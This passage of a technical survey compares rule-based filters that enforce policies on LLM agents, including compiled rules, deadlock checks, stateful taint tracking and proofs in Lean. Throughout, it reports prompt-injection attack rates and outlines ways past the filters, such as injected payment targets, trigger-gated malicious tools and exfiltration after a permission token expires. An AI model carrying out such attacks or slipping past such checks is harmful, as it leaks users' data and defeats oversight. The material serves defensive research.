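| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

RESOLVE repaired ten of the 36 defective candidates and rejected the other 26. Most of the drop from 79 candidates to ten rules is due to duplicates, since five runs over one document should produce most rules several times. The defect counts also include repeated mistakes, so the percentages do not measure the share of policy clauses that the model got wrong. For example, five of the eight airline candidates with a missing argument are copies of one misreading, in which the model attached a clause about travel insurance to the flight-update tool.

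The model used real tools and predicates but combined them in ways that can't work. No candidate failed for naming a nonexistent tool. A larger commercial model made similar mistakes. Six of its 91 candidates read an argument the tool doesn't take. One rule in its finished set required authentication in the airline domain and would have blocked all 14 tools. NOMOS caught that rule when it repeated some of the checks while loading the file.

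Yu and colleagues tested what happens without the checks by drawing a new set of candidates, 69 for airline and 46 for retail, and compiling it with different checks switched off. A rule counts as inoperable if it blocks the only tools that could clear it, if no tool can clear it, or if its predicate reads an argument that the guarded tool lacks.

| Checks | Airline: inoperable rules | Retail: inoperable rules |
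|---|---|---|
| All | 0 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Without the check for rules that block their own release | 0 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Without the check on arguments | 3 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Without the check that some tool can clear the predicate | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| None | 8 of 14 | 3 of 5 |

The zeros in the first row are unsurprising because the definition of "inoperable" covers the three faults that the checks remove. The last row is more informative, as it shows that without any checks, most of the rules in both domains don't work and one retail rule stops every conversation at authentication.

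An inoperable rule can also fail by never blocking anything. In NOMOS's version for AgentDojo, the benchmark of injected instructions, a forbidden rule doesn't fire if the argument it reads is absent. One predicate looked for an argument named "recipient", but the email tool's argument is named "recipients", so the rule never stopped an email. On the messaging tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through rules with this kind of fault. NOMOS now replaces such a predicate with a broader one that also checks other arguments. After this change, none of the 15 attacks succeeded, but the agent's completion rate on tasks without attacks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

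### Fewer violations and more refusals

To measure violations on τ²-bench, Yu and colleagues wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, and applied them to the recorded conversations.

| | Calls that changed something | Calls that broke the policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no filter | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 39.2% |
| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 47.6% |
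| Retail, no filter | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 52.4% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 50.2% |

On the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the filter, which refused 226 attempts. It still completed at least as many tasks, because most of the changes it would otherwise have made were violations. The difference in task completion isn't statistically significant on either the airline or the retail tasks, but the filter significantly raised the chance of completing the same airline task two, three or four times in a row. On the retail tasks, the agent made almost as many changes with the filter as without it, so inactivity doesn't explain the drop in violations. Just over half of the 40 remaining retail violations are of two clauses for which NOMOS had no rule.

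The reference rules can contain the same mistake as the compiled ones. The airline policy lets basic-economy customers change cabin class without changing flights, but both rule sets block every use of the flight-update tool for basic-economy reservations. The reference rules agreed with all 228 airline refusals that the compiled rules produced on the recorded conversations. A second check, in which a stronger language model reviewed refusals in successful runs, led Yu and colleagues to four wrong refusals by the basic-economy rule.

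The compiled rules interfered with legitimate work most on some of the AgentDojo tasks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each group of tasks and compiled these policies into rules.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks, without and with NOMOS | Tasks completed without attacks, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
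| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Messaging | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The main rule in these sets blocks actions aimed at a person, account, address or web page that the user didn't name, although the banking version also allows payments to anyone in the transaction history. The rule blocks few legitimate actions when users say whom to pay or which hotel to book. But in a typical messaging task, the user asks the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to find the link in a message, which is also where it would find an attacker's link, so the rule blocks both. The losses on travel and banking could be due to chance, because those groups have only 20 and 16 tasks. The attack figures may also overstate how well the filter stops attacks, since Yu and colleagues knew the attacks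 when they wrote the policies. They acknowledge that several clauses for the travel, office and messaging tasks mention the things the attacks target.

### Replaying rules over old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still contradict the policy it came from. The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, NOMOS compiled this requirement into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

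The structural checks could not catch this error. The predicate and the tool both exist, and the rule doesn't block its own release. A rule with the correct meaning could use the same names, and the checks never compare the rule with the policy text.

NOMOS therefore replays the compiled rules over recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a filter. For each pair of a rule and a tool, it takes all calls to that tool in runs that completed the task and computes

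refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused ÷ all calls to the tool.

It flags a pairing of predicate and tool if the refusal rate reaches 90%. The payment-request rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls (95.9%). The same predicate guards the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The fault is therefore in the predicate's pairing with the payment-request tool, and deleting the whole rule would also have removed useful protection from the phone-line tool.

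This test needs no new test cases and no language model, but its evidence is indirect because a successful run may still contain a forbidden call. On the retail tasks, 52 of the 239 successful runs without the filter broke the policy at least once. A correct rule can therefore have a high refusal rate. The airline confirmation rule would have refused five of six booking calls (83.3%), largely because the unfiltered agent often made several changes after a single "yes". The 90% threshold separates this rule from the faulty one, but Yu and colleagues chose it already knowing about the faulty rule. It has caught only that rule, so we can't tell how well it would work on another policy.

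The replay also cannot detect rules that are too weak, because a rule that refuses nothing gets a perfect score. In the AgentDojo travel tasks, the policy allowed the agent to create only calendar events that the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so it allowed an injected event. Yu and colleagues didn't run the replay on these tasks, but a low refusal rate would not have revealed the defect. Checking whether a predicate means the same as the policy sentence is a separate problem, and neither the structural checks nor the replay solves it.

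*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes another compiler that uses past behaviour. For each tool that can change data, it turns a policy into questions, rules and code, and then repairs the code using the flags the code raised on logged calls.

### Rules that deadlock together

RESOLVE checks whether a rule blocks its own release, but it doesn't check whether two rules block each other's. Suppose a shop's filter has these rules:

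- Block the order lookup until the customer is verified.
- Block the verification tool until the agent has looked up an order.

Each rule passes when checked alone because it doesn't block the tool that would clear it. Together, the two rules leave the agent unable to use either tool, because each blocks the tool that would clear the other. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wrote a file with two such rules, using predicates from NOMOS's vocabulary, and it loaded without a warning. Finding these deadlocks in general requires searching sequences of calls.

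### Who decides what a correct rule is

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar. Gemini 3 Pro generates the rules, and two critics check them. The first is a program that uses Cedar's own tools to look for errors of form, rules without effect and contradictions. The second is a language model that uses a fixed rubric to judge whether the rules match the original text.

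Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on a benchmark of tasks with medical records, for which other researchers had prepared a policy of 88 rules and hand-coded 23 of them. They replayed 300 recorded runs in which the agent had never broken any of the 23. The Cedar rules blocked 167 of these runs, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy, which is plausible. But these were ordinary tasks without attacks, and a filter that refuses every write would also have blocked all 86. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, treat frequent refusals in successful runs as a warning. Without a judgement on whether each refusal was right, the figures can't distinguish wide coverage from excessive strictness.

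A much stronger technical guarantee comes from Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, together with a contract made up of preconditions and postconditions. A program verifier called Nagini then tries to prove

{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the preconditions C_pre hold when the function p starts, the postconditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the model gets the error and revises the code or the contract. Before this stage, the system asks the user about ambiguities in the request (or chooses the most plausible reading if nobody answers) and runs generated tests.

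A function counts as correct here if it fulfils its contract, but a language model writes both the function and the contract. Suppose a policy allows refunds below 50 euros and the model misreads this as "up to 50". If it makes the same mistake in the code and the contract, the proof succeeds and the filter allows a refund of exactly 50 euros. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the contract by hand. A language model also extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data at run time, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

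VeriGuard's experiments don't show how much its proof stage contributes. VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate on the ASB benchmark to zero for all four models tested, but so did a simpler guardrail that uses a language model to check whether each action complies with the policy. Agents completed more tasks with VeriGuard than with the simpler guardrail (63.3% versus 40.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example). In a test that added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the proof stage. On a benchmark of rules for web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about one in eleven of its refusals blocked an allowed action.

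Compiled rules can also be checked with tests, which take less work than proofs. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) compile a policy document into guard code for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe the method, a language model makes up examples of compliant and forbidden calls, and the compiler turns these into tests and revises the code until it passes. A separate suite of 61 hand-written tests then scores the result. The generated tests have the same weakness as a generated contract, because a model that overlooks a clause may leave it out of both the code and the tests. The hand-written suite is an independent check, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of.

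*PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that this guard code also has no access to the conversation. It therefore can't check whether the customer has confirmed a change, however good the tests are. In NOMOS's airline runs, the confirmation rule accounted for 61% of all refusals.

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that check whether coding agents follow a project's rules. Each checker has to pass three generated tests: one that satisfies the rule, one that violates it and one to which it doesn't apply. The third can reveal a checker that reports violations outside its rule's scope. As a final check, experts compare the checker with the rule's original wording.

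We can measure a rule set's errors directly on cases already labelled as dangerous or harmless. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that the rules flag. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) introduces AgentSpec, a language for rules that a filter enforces while an agent runs, and reports such figures for rules written by OpenAI's o1 model. For embodied agents, such as household robots, precision was 95.56% and recall 70.96%, so few of the flagged cases were harmless, but the rules missed nearly three in ten dangerous ones. In other tests, the rules identified 87.26% of risky code and kept a self-driving car from breaking traffic laws in five of eight scenarios. Structural checks like NOMOS's would not detect most such misses, because a rule set can be well-formed and still not cover a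 danger. Labelled cases can reveal these misses, but only for the dangers they include.

A person may need to interpret what an automatic check flags. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that compiles policies into workflows, graphs of the steps an agent may take. A program checks that every step is reachable and that some path authorizes each tool that can change data. It found no faults in the airline and retail workflows, but in the telecom workflow it flagged the tool that switches off data roaming, because no path led to it. A manual review ruled out a compiler error. The policy tells the agent how to switch roaming on but never authorizes it to switch roaming off, so the workflow correctly omits the tool.

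## Filters with memory: conflicts that appear only over a sequence of tool calls

To enforce "only after approval", a filter has to remember approvals, and to enforce "never after reading secret data", it has to remember what the agent has read. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which a coding agent may read a company's server inventory but must not send it to an outside website. The agent runs three commands:

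1. It uploads a harmless status report to the site.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It runs the first command again.

The filter should allow the first upload and refuse the second, although the two commands are identical. A filter that checks each command separately makes the same decision for both, so it gets one of them wrong.

A filter with states can tell the two uploads apart, but it is harder to check. Even if every state passes the tests for gaps and conflicts and leaves the agent some permitted action, the filter may still block every sequence of calls that leads to the action the customer needs.

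### Finding tools the agent can never reach

Two rules can deadlock when each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other, as in the pair that NOMOS loaded without a warning. A simple algorithm finds such deadlocks from two lists for each tool: the facts that must hold before the filter permits a call, and the facts that a successful call establishes.

1. Start with the facts that hold at the beginning of a conversation.
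2. Add every tool whose preconditions are all among the facts collected so far. The first round always adds the unguarded tools.
3. Add the facts that these tools can establish.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing, then report the tools that are still missing.

Suppose a shop's agent has five tools, and no facts hold at the start.

| Tool | Facts it needs | Fact it establishes |
|---|---|---|
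| Product search | none | none |
| Handover to a person | none | none |
| Order lookup | customer verified | order seen |
| Verification | order seen | customer verified |
| Refund | customer verified, order seen | none |

The first round adds the search and the handover. Neither establishes a fact, so the second round adds nothing and the algorithm reports the other three tools. The non-blocking check would have passed this filter because the agent can always search or hand over.

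The refund is blocked by a circle of preconditions, not by a fault in its own rule. The refund needs a verified customer, verification needs an order, and the order lookup needs a verified customer. A program can find such causes by tracing each missing fact to the tools that would establish it. With finitely many tools, the trace always ends in a circle or at a fact that no tool establishes. If the shop introduces a tool that verifies customers by email address and has no preconditions, the first round adds that tool, the second adds the order lookup, and the third adds the refund and the old verification tool.

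Every round except the last adds at least one tool, so a hundred tools take at most about 10,000 checks. The answer is exact if established facts stay true and the rules never require a fact to be absent:

- The agent can reach every tool that the algorithm adds. It can call the tools in the order in which the algorithm added them, and since no fact disappears, each tool's preconditions hold when its turn comes.
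- The agent cannot reach any tool that the algorithm reports. Suppose a run did include such a tool, and take the first call to one. All earlier calls were to tools that the algorithm had added, so it had also collected the facts they established. It would then have added this tool too.

"Reach" here means that at least one run gets to the tool, though a customer may still give the wrong email address and never pass verification. The algorithm assumes that every tool can succeed, whereas a safety game treats the environment as an adversary of the filter.

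### When facts expire or exclude one another

Facts often do not persist. An approval may cover a single payment, a login may time out, and reading a secret file may rule out uploads for the rest of the session. If the algorithm ignores these restrictions, every tool it reports as unreachable is still unreachable, because the restrictions can only make fewer tools reachable. But it misses some faults. Suppose a refund needs both the customer's confirmation and a manager's approval, each obtained through a separate tool and each covering only the next tool call. The algorithm counts the refund as reachable, but the agent can never make one, because obtaining the second permission cancels the first.

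An exact answer now requires searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the desired call, where actions can both add and remove facts. Computer scientists call this planning. In general it is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Planning is at least as hard as finding a gap in a rule set, and probably harder.

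The shortest sequence of tool calls that leads to a conflict can be extremely long. Suppose there are n facts, numbered from 1 to n, and tool k can be called only when facts 1 to k − 1 hold and fact k does not. Calling it makes fact k true and all the lower ones false. The facts then change like the digits of a binary counter, so an agent that starts with none of them true needs 2ⁿ − 1 calls to make them all true. That is seven calls for three facts and over a billion for thirty. Nobody would write such a policy on purpose, and a policy with a dozen yes/no facts has only 4,096 states, which a program can search completely.

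### Permissions that exclude each other

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) checks policies in which permissions can expire and exclude one another. Before each tool call, the agent must obtain a capability token, a signed permission for one action on one resource. Each token is limited to one session, a set time and a set number of calls. A prerequisite rule requires the agent to hold a valid token for another tool first, and an exclusion rule forbids it to hold tokens from two groups at once. In the paper's banking policy, for example, the agent needs a balance token to obtain a payment token, which lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

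The analyser checks the policy before it is used. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it classified all 28 pairs and found that six were prohibited. It also found that the agent could never use the tool for deleting a customer, because the tool's prerequisite and exclusion rules conflict. This could happen if deleting a record required both a read token and a delete token, while another rule forbade holding the two together. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they would make the filter refuse every deletion. An algorithm that ignored exclusions would have listed the tool as reachable.

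Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao corrected a similar pattern in the banking policy. The analyser then classified all 55 pairs of the 11 capabilities and found nine prohibited pairs. It also confirmed that the agent could obtain the permissions for all six declared workflows.

The results for pairs cover only permissions the agent can hold at the same time. Under the customer-service policy, it can never hold permission to read sensitive data together with permission to communicate externally. But if an expired token no longer counts as held, the agent could read the data, wait for the token to expire and then obtain permission to send an email with the data still in its context. A rule against sending anything after reading secrets therefore needs a fact that remains true after the token expires.

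The filter also keeps a trust score for each agent, which can block legitimate work. By default, the score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value after each refusal or other anomaly. Each normal outcome restores 1% of the distance to 1. The payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8. A single refusal at the starting score lowers it to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes before it can make a payment. The analyser covers prerequisites, exclusions and workflows, so it would not report this problem.

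On the AgentDojo benchmark, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o as the agent and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, it lowered the task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before these tests but had written them with the benchmark's user tasks in view, and they ran each test once. Some of the attacks that still succeeded targeted only the agent's written answer, which a filter on tool calls doesn't cover. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't protect.

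### Rules over a graph of causes

A filter can also record which earlier events may have influenced an action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, do this with FORGE. It stores messages, tool calls and results as nodes in a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. The policy is written in Datalog, whose rules derive new facts from known ones. One such policy says:

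- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries secrets.
- Refuse an action if it sends data to an outside recipient, is tainted and carries secrets.

The first two rules are recursive (they refer to the property they define), so they follow influence through any number of steps. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains hidden instructions, opens an internal file and then tries to email an outside address. The email depends on both the document and the file, so FORGE blocks it. This rule would not apply to an email that depended only on the document.

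The graph also helps when several agents work at once, because the order of events in a log doesn't show which event influenced which. In one test, a team of agents investigated drug side effects, and a rule allowed an agent to query a database of drug labels only after approval in its current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.

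FORGE always reaches a verdict while the agent is running, because it evaluates the rules on one finite graph. Before deployment, an analyser can look for four things:

- Contradiction: can an action satisfy both an allow rule and a refuse rule?
- Redundancy: would every verdict stay the same without a given rule?
- Subsumption: does a more general rule already cover every case of a given one?
- Reachability: under what conditions would the policy permit or block a given action?

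These questions concern every possible graph, and there are infinitely many. A rule is redundant if removing it leaves an equivalent policy. As with Rego, which is also based on Datalog, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a rule is redundant.

This is because recursive rules can describe grammars. For example, they can say that two events are connected by a path on which every "open" has a matching "close", properly nested. Two such programs are equivalent exactly when their grammars generate the same sequences, and no algorithm can decide that for all such grammars. Equivalence is still decidable for some simpler recursive rules, including ones like the taint rules above, which derive facts about one event at a time. But FORGE also allows "not" and calls to outside functions, and policies that use them fall outside that simpler class.

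Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are not always complete for fully recursive policies. Their evaluation covers compliance, task success and overhead, so it doesn't show how often the checks find real faults.

The guarantee at run time holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the facts it records are accurate. A missing edge can hide a leak, so FORGE errs towards recording too many edges. It treats each language model response as dependent on the whole conversation so far, which means one untrusted document taints everything the agent does afterwards.

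This caution can prevent an agent from completing its tasks. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o and a prompt that repeated the user's request, 14.1% of attacks succeeded without FORGE, and the agent completed 83.7% of tasks when there was no attack. A policy that refused consequential actions after any untrusted input cut the attack success rate to 0.6% but also cut task completion to 33.2%. Another policy instead checked whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from. With that policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

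### Proofs for runs of any length

The text of a coding agent's command is often not enough for a filter to predict the command's effects. A one-line command may start a script that reads and sends dozens of files. The Tether system therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests and records its system calls. It translates the system calls into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and makes the command's changes permanent only if the policy permits every action.

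Tether stores the agent's privilege level, a security label for every file and website, and a label for the agent's context, which is the material the agent has seen so far. In the inventory example, copying labels the report "sensitive", so Tether blocks the second upload. If the data passed through a chain of temporary files, each of them would get the label too.

Sistla and colleagues prove properties of a policy by induction, which covers runs of any length. Suppose the labels rise from public through internal and sensitive to secret, and the property is that the agent's context never rises above sensitive. The proof has two parts:

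- Start: the agent's context is at most sensitive at the beginning. The proof assumes this.
- Step: if the context is at most sensitive before an action, it is at most sensitive afterwards. Only two of the 11 actions change the context's label, reading a resource and receiving data from the network. The policy permits them only if the source is at most sensitive. The new label is the higher of the two labels, so it is at most sensitive too. A refused action changes nothing.

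The property therefore holds after any number of actions. Harder properties need extra facts in the induction. For example, proving that inventory data never reaches the outside site also requires proving that every file containing that data keeps a label of at least "sensitive".

A language model writes the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean rejects any that are incorrect. If the model fails to produce a proof, the policy may be wrong, or the model may not have found the right argument. Sistla and colleagues therefore also have the model search for a counterexample, a sequence of permitted actions that breaks the property. For example, if nothing restricted what the agent could receive, a single download of secret data into its context would break the property. Lean can confirm that a counterexample is valid, which proves the policy wrong and shows what to fix. The search has a limited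 budget, so the policy may still be wrong even if the model finds no counterexample.

They proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules, including that secret data never leaves the local network and that the agent cannot gain higher privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. All seven would also hold for a policy that refuses everything, as would ActGov's assertions about what must never be allowed.

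Sistla and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command.

| Filter | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% (74 of 1,590) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

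The 100% result comes from tests that included only runs whose every action Tether can model, which excludes runs that use databases or background processes. The tests also excluded attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 22% to 28% of the runs in the two benchmarks require a judgement about content. They refined the policy by testing it repeatedly on benchmark runs, so it may perform worse in a new environment.

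Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from reading secret or sensitive files. A text search through the whole file system, for instance, opens every file, so Tether has to treat the agent as having seen them all. None of the 11 actions lowers the context's label, so one careless search can remove some of the agent's permissions for the rest of the session.

### Rules about the past

Tether's proofs concern what a policy achieves. The main theorem in *LEANGUARD* concerns the program that evaluates the rules, and establishes that its verdicts match their formal meaning. The rules can refer to earlier events with three operators:

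- PREVIOUS p: p held at the preceding event.
- ONCE p: p held at some earlier event.
- SINCE p q: q held at an earlier event, and p has held ever since.

A rule that depends on earlier events can count only those within a time window or those about the same customer, conversation or order. Without such a limit, looking up one order could permit a refund for another.

The operators mirror the forward-looking operators of linear temporal logic. When the history is read from the newest event to the oldest, "previous" becomes "next", "once" becomes "eventually" and "since" becomes "until". This gives every rule a precise meaning independent of the program. The theorem covers all rules and histories, and the complete decision to admit a call. LeanGuard refuses a call if a value that a rule needs is missing, even where a "not" in the rule would otherwise turn the missing value into a permission.

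The theorem doesn't show that an agent can finish its work. In the medical tasks of DTap, a security benchmark, LeanGuard denied the call that registers a patient. Most later calls failed because the patient did not exist, and the agents completed only 0.3% of the harmless medical tasks. The reachability algorithm could have found this conflict before any test if someone had listed "patient registered" as a fact that the later tools need.

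DTap's other results also depend heavily on the permissions LeanGuard was given. Across all seven areas tested, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, mostly because the agents had no permission to write data. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need to write anything, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and completion of harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

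On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, five models made at least 33 forbidden changes without LeanGuard and none with it, as the design guarantees. Task success was 72.7% without the filter, 68.9% with plain refusals and 70.9% when LeanGuard also explained them. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 411 broke a rule about earlier events, for example by acting before the customer had been authenticated. LeanGuard can also search for a similar call and prove that the rules permit it. In replays, it found a permitted call for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument. Changing an argument doesn't help when an earlier step is missing, because the agent must make another call first.

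The proofs start from the records that LeanGuard receives. They don't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent, and some of the consent records in the tests were wrong.

### Restoring a checkpoint

All these filters assume the history only grows. But some agent systems can save a checkpoint and return to it, or fork a task into branches and merge them. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, obtains the school's approval and authorizes payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to look at another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay the second supplier as well.

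The filter's own record must therefore survive the restore and show which calls refer to the same action, so that a repeated approval request reuses the existing approval. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorizations and still require opposite verdicts if they link these items differently.

Their checker decides whether a fork, restore or merge is safe before it takes effect:

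1. It finds every sequence of calls that would complete the task without breaking the policy, given what has already happened.
2. It removes any sequence that could pass through a point where some required result is still possible in the workflow but can no longer be completed safely.
3. It continues until there is nothing more to remove. If no sequence is left, it rejects the change and returns a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise the system may permit exactly the remaining sequences.

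Suppose a software team wants to keep two plans available. In a normal release, approval comes before deployment. In an emergency, deployment comes first and a report follows. The policy permits both orders but forbids approval after deployment, so each plan is safe alone. But if the system allows deployment first, the normal plan can finish only in the forbidden order, so the checker removes the emergency sequence. The emergency plan is still required but now has no safe way to finish, so the checker rejects the combination.

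The remaining sequences form the largest safe set, like the winning region of a safety game, so the filter refuses no more than necessary. They can serve as a filter automaton with one state for each possible beginning of a sequence.

A verdict applies only to the record the checker examined. Another call may go through before the new rules take effect, so the system has to check the record again and switch to the new rules in a single step. Zheng and colleagues verified the finite checker in Lean and ran it on tasks with 2 to 128 possible results. The system must know in advance which calls are relevant, in what orders they can occur and which results the task requires. A purchase with fixed steps meets this condition more easily than an open-ended task that the agent plans as it goes.

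## What the checks leave out when inputs are open-ended

All the checks described so far begin with a typed event. A solver can prove that a filter never allows a refund when the "verified" field is "no". But the agent's real inputs are emails, photographs and web pages, and the proof doesn't cover the labelling step that turns them into fields, so the filter could still allow a refund to an unverified customer who was labelled as verified.

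The main obstacle is that nobody has a formula that a program could evaluate on the text of an email to determine, correctly every time, whether the customer has returned the kettle. The infinite number of possible emails matters less, since solvers can also handle infinitely many amounts.

### Two situations with the same typed event

Let ℓ be the labelling step. Suppose two raw inputs s and t arrive in the same filter state q and produce the same typed event, so ℓ(s) = ℓ(t) = e. The shop wants the filter to allow the refund for s and refuse it for t. No rule set can get both right, and the proof takes two lines:

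- The verdict depends only on q and e, so s and t get the same verdict.
- If that verdict is "allow", it is wrong for t, and if it is "refuse", it is wrong for s.

A filter with memory has the same problem unless the events leading up to s and t differ. The definition of a faithful filter also doesn't work here, because it compares the filter's verdict on e with a single intended verdict, but e has two.

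Suppose 100 customers tell the shop that they have posted their kettles back, and the labelling step gives all of them the same typed event, but five of them haven't posted anything. A rule that allows this event wrongly pays those five, and a rule that refuses it turns away 95 honest customers, so every rule set makes at least five mistakes. The shop can lower that minimum by having the labelling step also check the warehouse records, because most of the honest customers will then eventually have a different event from the five who posted nothing.

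*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) shows the effect of better information in an experiment. Its system decides whether an agent may use a third-party tool at all, before it checks individual calls. The experiment used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. Each malicious tool keeps the function and description of a harmless tool but secretly does something else, such as sending documents to an outside server. A program turned the evidence about each tool into facts. Three methods then used these same facts to decide whether to reject the tool: rules in a logic programming language, a hand-written scoring program and a language model. The table gives the share of the 16 tools that each method classified correctly.

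| Evidence used | Logic rules | Scoring program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Also system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Also effects seen in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Also analysis of the source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

The malicious tools include three variants of a harmless GitHub client. All four have the same description, so no method can distinguish them by description alone. With only descriptions, the logic rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones, while the language model accepted every tool. Both methods scored 50%.

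Adding the source code made the results worse, because it revealed powerful functions in harmless tools too. The logic rules then rejected two of the eight harmless tools, including one for controlling a terminal. With only 16 tools, each one changes the score by about six percentage points, so the small differences mean little. An attacker can also evade trial runs with a tool that steals data only when it receives a particular input. If the trial doesn't include that input, the tool produces the same facts as a harmless one.

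Ravindran and Deochake say their rules are an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete. A wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still produce a wrong decision.

### Four failures that a solver does not detect

A filter with rules that pass every check can still fail in four ways, and each needs a different repair.

| Failure | Example in the refund shop | Repair |
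|---|---|---|
| A label is wrong | "Item returned" is "yes", but the customer never posted the kettle | Get the value from a more reliable source |
| A field is missing | The record doesn't include whether the shop has already refunded this order | Add the field |
| A predicate doesn't mean what the policy means | The policy requires a return in good condition, but "returned" is true as soon as any parcel arrives | Redefine the predicate |
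| An action never passes through the filter | The agent can issue vouchers with a tool that the filter doesn't cover | Route the tool through the filter |

A wrong label and a mismatched predicate can look alike. The third row shows a mismatched predicate. The warehouse has recorded the parcel's arrival correctly, so the label is accurate by its own definition, but the shop is recording the wrong thing, and more reliable scanning would not help.

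### Wrong labels

Chen, Kang and Li (2025) built *ShieldAgent* to supervise web agents. It allows for some errors but not for wrong labels. GPT-4o extracts rules from laws and company handbooks, translates them into temporal logic, and revises them to be more precise and easier to check. Human experts may correct the result. When the supervised agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses a set of tools to label each predicate in the relevant rules true or false.

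Chen and colleagues expect some of the extracted rules to be inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause too many false alarms. Each rule therefore gets a weight, learned from real or simulated data. ShieldAgent compares two possibilities, taking the action and not taking it. The probability of each is proportional to e^S, where S is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. The filter allows the action if

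P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the user sets.

Suppose the only rule is "pay only recipients whom the user named", with a weight of 3, and ε is −0.1. An agent tries to pay an account whose number it found in an injected instruction.

- With the correct label, paying breaks the rule and not paying satisfies it. The probabilities are 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, and 0.95. The difference is −0.9, so the filter blocks the payment.
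- If ShieldAgent wrongly decides that the user named the recipient, both possibilities satisfy the rule. Each has a probability of 0.5 and the difference is zero, so the filter allows the payment.

Raising the weight to 30 doesn't change the second result. The weights represent uncertainty about the rules, but the formula uses the predicates' truth values as given.

On a benchmark of recorded web-agent runs, ShieldAgent found 90.1% of the rule violations and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. These figures cover the whole system, so they combine errors from wrong rules and wrong labels.

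A label can also be wrong because the agent supplies it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* describes a filter that lets an airline agent cancel a ticket only for its owner. The original cancellation tool takes only the ticket number. The filtered version also takes the customer's user number, which the agent fills in, and checks that this user owns the ticket. A check like this passes even if the agent enters the owner's number while talking to somebody else. The airline can avoid this by taking the number from the logged-in session.

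### Missing fields and limited sensors

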